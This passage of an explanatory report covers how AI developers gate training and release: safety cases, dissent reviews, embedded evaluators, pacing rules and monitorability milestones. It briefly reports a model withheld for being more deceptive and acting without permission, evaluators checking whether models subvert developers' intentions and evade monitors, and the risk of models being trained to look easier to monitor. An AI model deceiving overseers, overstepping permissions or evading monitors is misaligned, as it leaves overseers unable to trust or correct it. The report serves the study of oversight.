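AI developers have begun to set up their own decision gates. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding what it does.) OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate.

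卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing the safety case for a training run. In a dissent report, a colleague from outside the group that wrote the case looks for flaws in its argument and separately estimates the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

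By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Bad test results can therefore stop a release. The harder case is when the results look good but the argument built on them is wrong.

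A dissent report could help there, because its author can ask what the pieces of evidence have in common. But the author works for the same company and may share its assumptions. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before he resigned. CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* quotes him saying that the company "is failing to achieve the level of care" he thinks necessary. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

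### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outsiders are more likely to question a company's assumptions, but they have usually seen only the finished model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings tested.

*Embedded evaluators* work inside the company and can examine training as well. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had started working there, with roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot see customer data and generally cannot see the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can black out passages in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can object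 publicly if it thinks Anthropic has blacked out too much.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These questions are relevant because the answers could serve as premises of a safety case, but somebody must still judge whether those premises are enough to show that the models are safe. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

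It is less clear how independent such evaluators are. In early October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, but it reserves the right to approve reports by firms it has not worked with before. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

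The security consultant Jacob Krell objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. They could still choose a few claims, some at random, and check those thoroughly, which would probably reveal more than skimming everything.

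### Pacing automated research

Developers can also give people more time to check by slowing the research. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January, and it says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Earlier in November, METR had reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

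If new frontier models would otherwise appear every 120 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, while Amodei's longer wait would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. The critical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original training date and the delay. Embedded evaluators could verify such dates if the company let them.

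The 14-day rule also exempts research on alignment, security and safety, which gives this work a head start over capabilities work. But a new model can begin at once on the research that later safety assessments will rely on, so people get no extra time to check that research before it accumulates.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would tie the pace to how well people can check AI rather than to a number of days. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. He would set the limits partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that typically gives the correct next word or word fragment a probability of 1/8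 has a perplexity of 8.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that the first milestone should concern *monitorability*, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This comes closer to the purpose of pacing than a fixed 14-day wait, which can end without anyone having checked anything. But perplexity measures capability rather than danger, and laboratories can compare perplexity figures only if they use the same text, divided into words and fragments in the same way. A developer under pressure to reach the milestone might also train its models to look easier to monitor than they are.

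The measures differ greatly in who does the work and what they cost. Few have a published cost estimate, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives one for OpenAI's monitoring.

| Measure | Who does the work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clay's conditions (International Business Times) | Referees, and mathematicians who use the result | At least two years after publication, mostly at the winner's expense |
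| Statement of AI use (Celik and Al-Hashimi) | Authors | A short passage in the paper |
| Four decision points (Eigner and colleagues) | The researcher responsible for the claims | 91 seconds of tool time for two simple claims, and an unmeasured amount of human time |
| Shared record of checks (Zong and Zhang) | Researchers who already read the work, and a consortium to verify identities and enforce rules | No estimate yet |
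| Safety cases and monitoring (Help Net Security) | Training teams, an internal critic and senior leaders | Delays to research, and about 20% more computing for the model use being monitored |
| Embedded evaluators (Tom's Guide) | Nonprofits and consultancies | Staff time, which Anthropic pays for at Accenture, while nonprofits would use their own funds |
| Waiting period (The Straits Times) | The developer | 14 days for each new frontier model, or 60 to 90 under Amodei's proposal |

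### Objections to waiting

Waiting can cost lives if the result is a treatment. One more check is worth the delay only if

p · d · L > C,

where *d* is the share of errors the check would catch and *C* is the cost of doing it, including the benefits lost in the meantime. If *p* is 2.5% and the check catches half of the errors, a mistake has to be more than 80 times as costly as the check. Many reversible uses fall short of that, and there the objection is right. People can also avoid most of the delay by starting with limited use, as doctors do in a clinical trial.

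Concerns about competition are harder to answer, because if careful developers fall behind, less careful ones may build the most capable systems. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it does not know whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Amodei, as quoted by Tech Trenches, has written that holding back Anthropic's Mythos model from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He argues that good practices spread once job candidates and customers reward them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that this happens but replies that a company racing for the lead to set an example also makes others race.

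Measures that take little effort, such as dissent reports, are worth adopting whatever rivals do. Long waits probably need an agreement whose members can check on one another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, but the White House accord that they and other companies signed in September is voluntary.

Another worry is that the person responsible for approval will approve everything. Celik and Al-Hashimi concede that the record of a check can hide how superficial it was. Planting errors to see whether the reviewer catches them is a better way to detect this than logging human corrections. At OpenAI, a useful test would be whether a senior leader ever vetoes a run that the training team wanted to continue.

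People already fly in aircraft they could not inspect and trust instruments that only specialists understand, so it would be inconsistent to reject a machine-checked theorem or a well-tested detector design merely because few people can follow it. But trust in aircraft rests on decades of accident investigations, and a new AI system has no such record. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, which a bank cannot do with its regulator.
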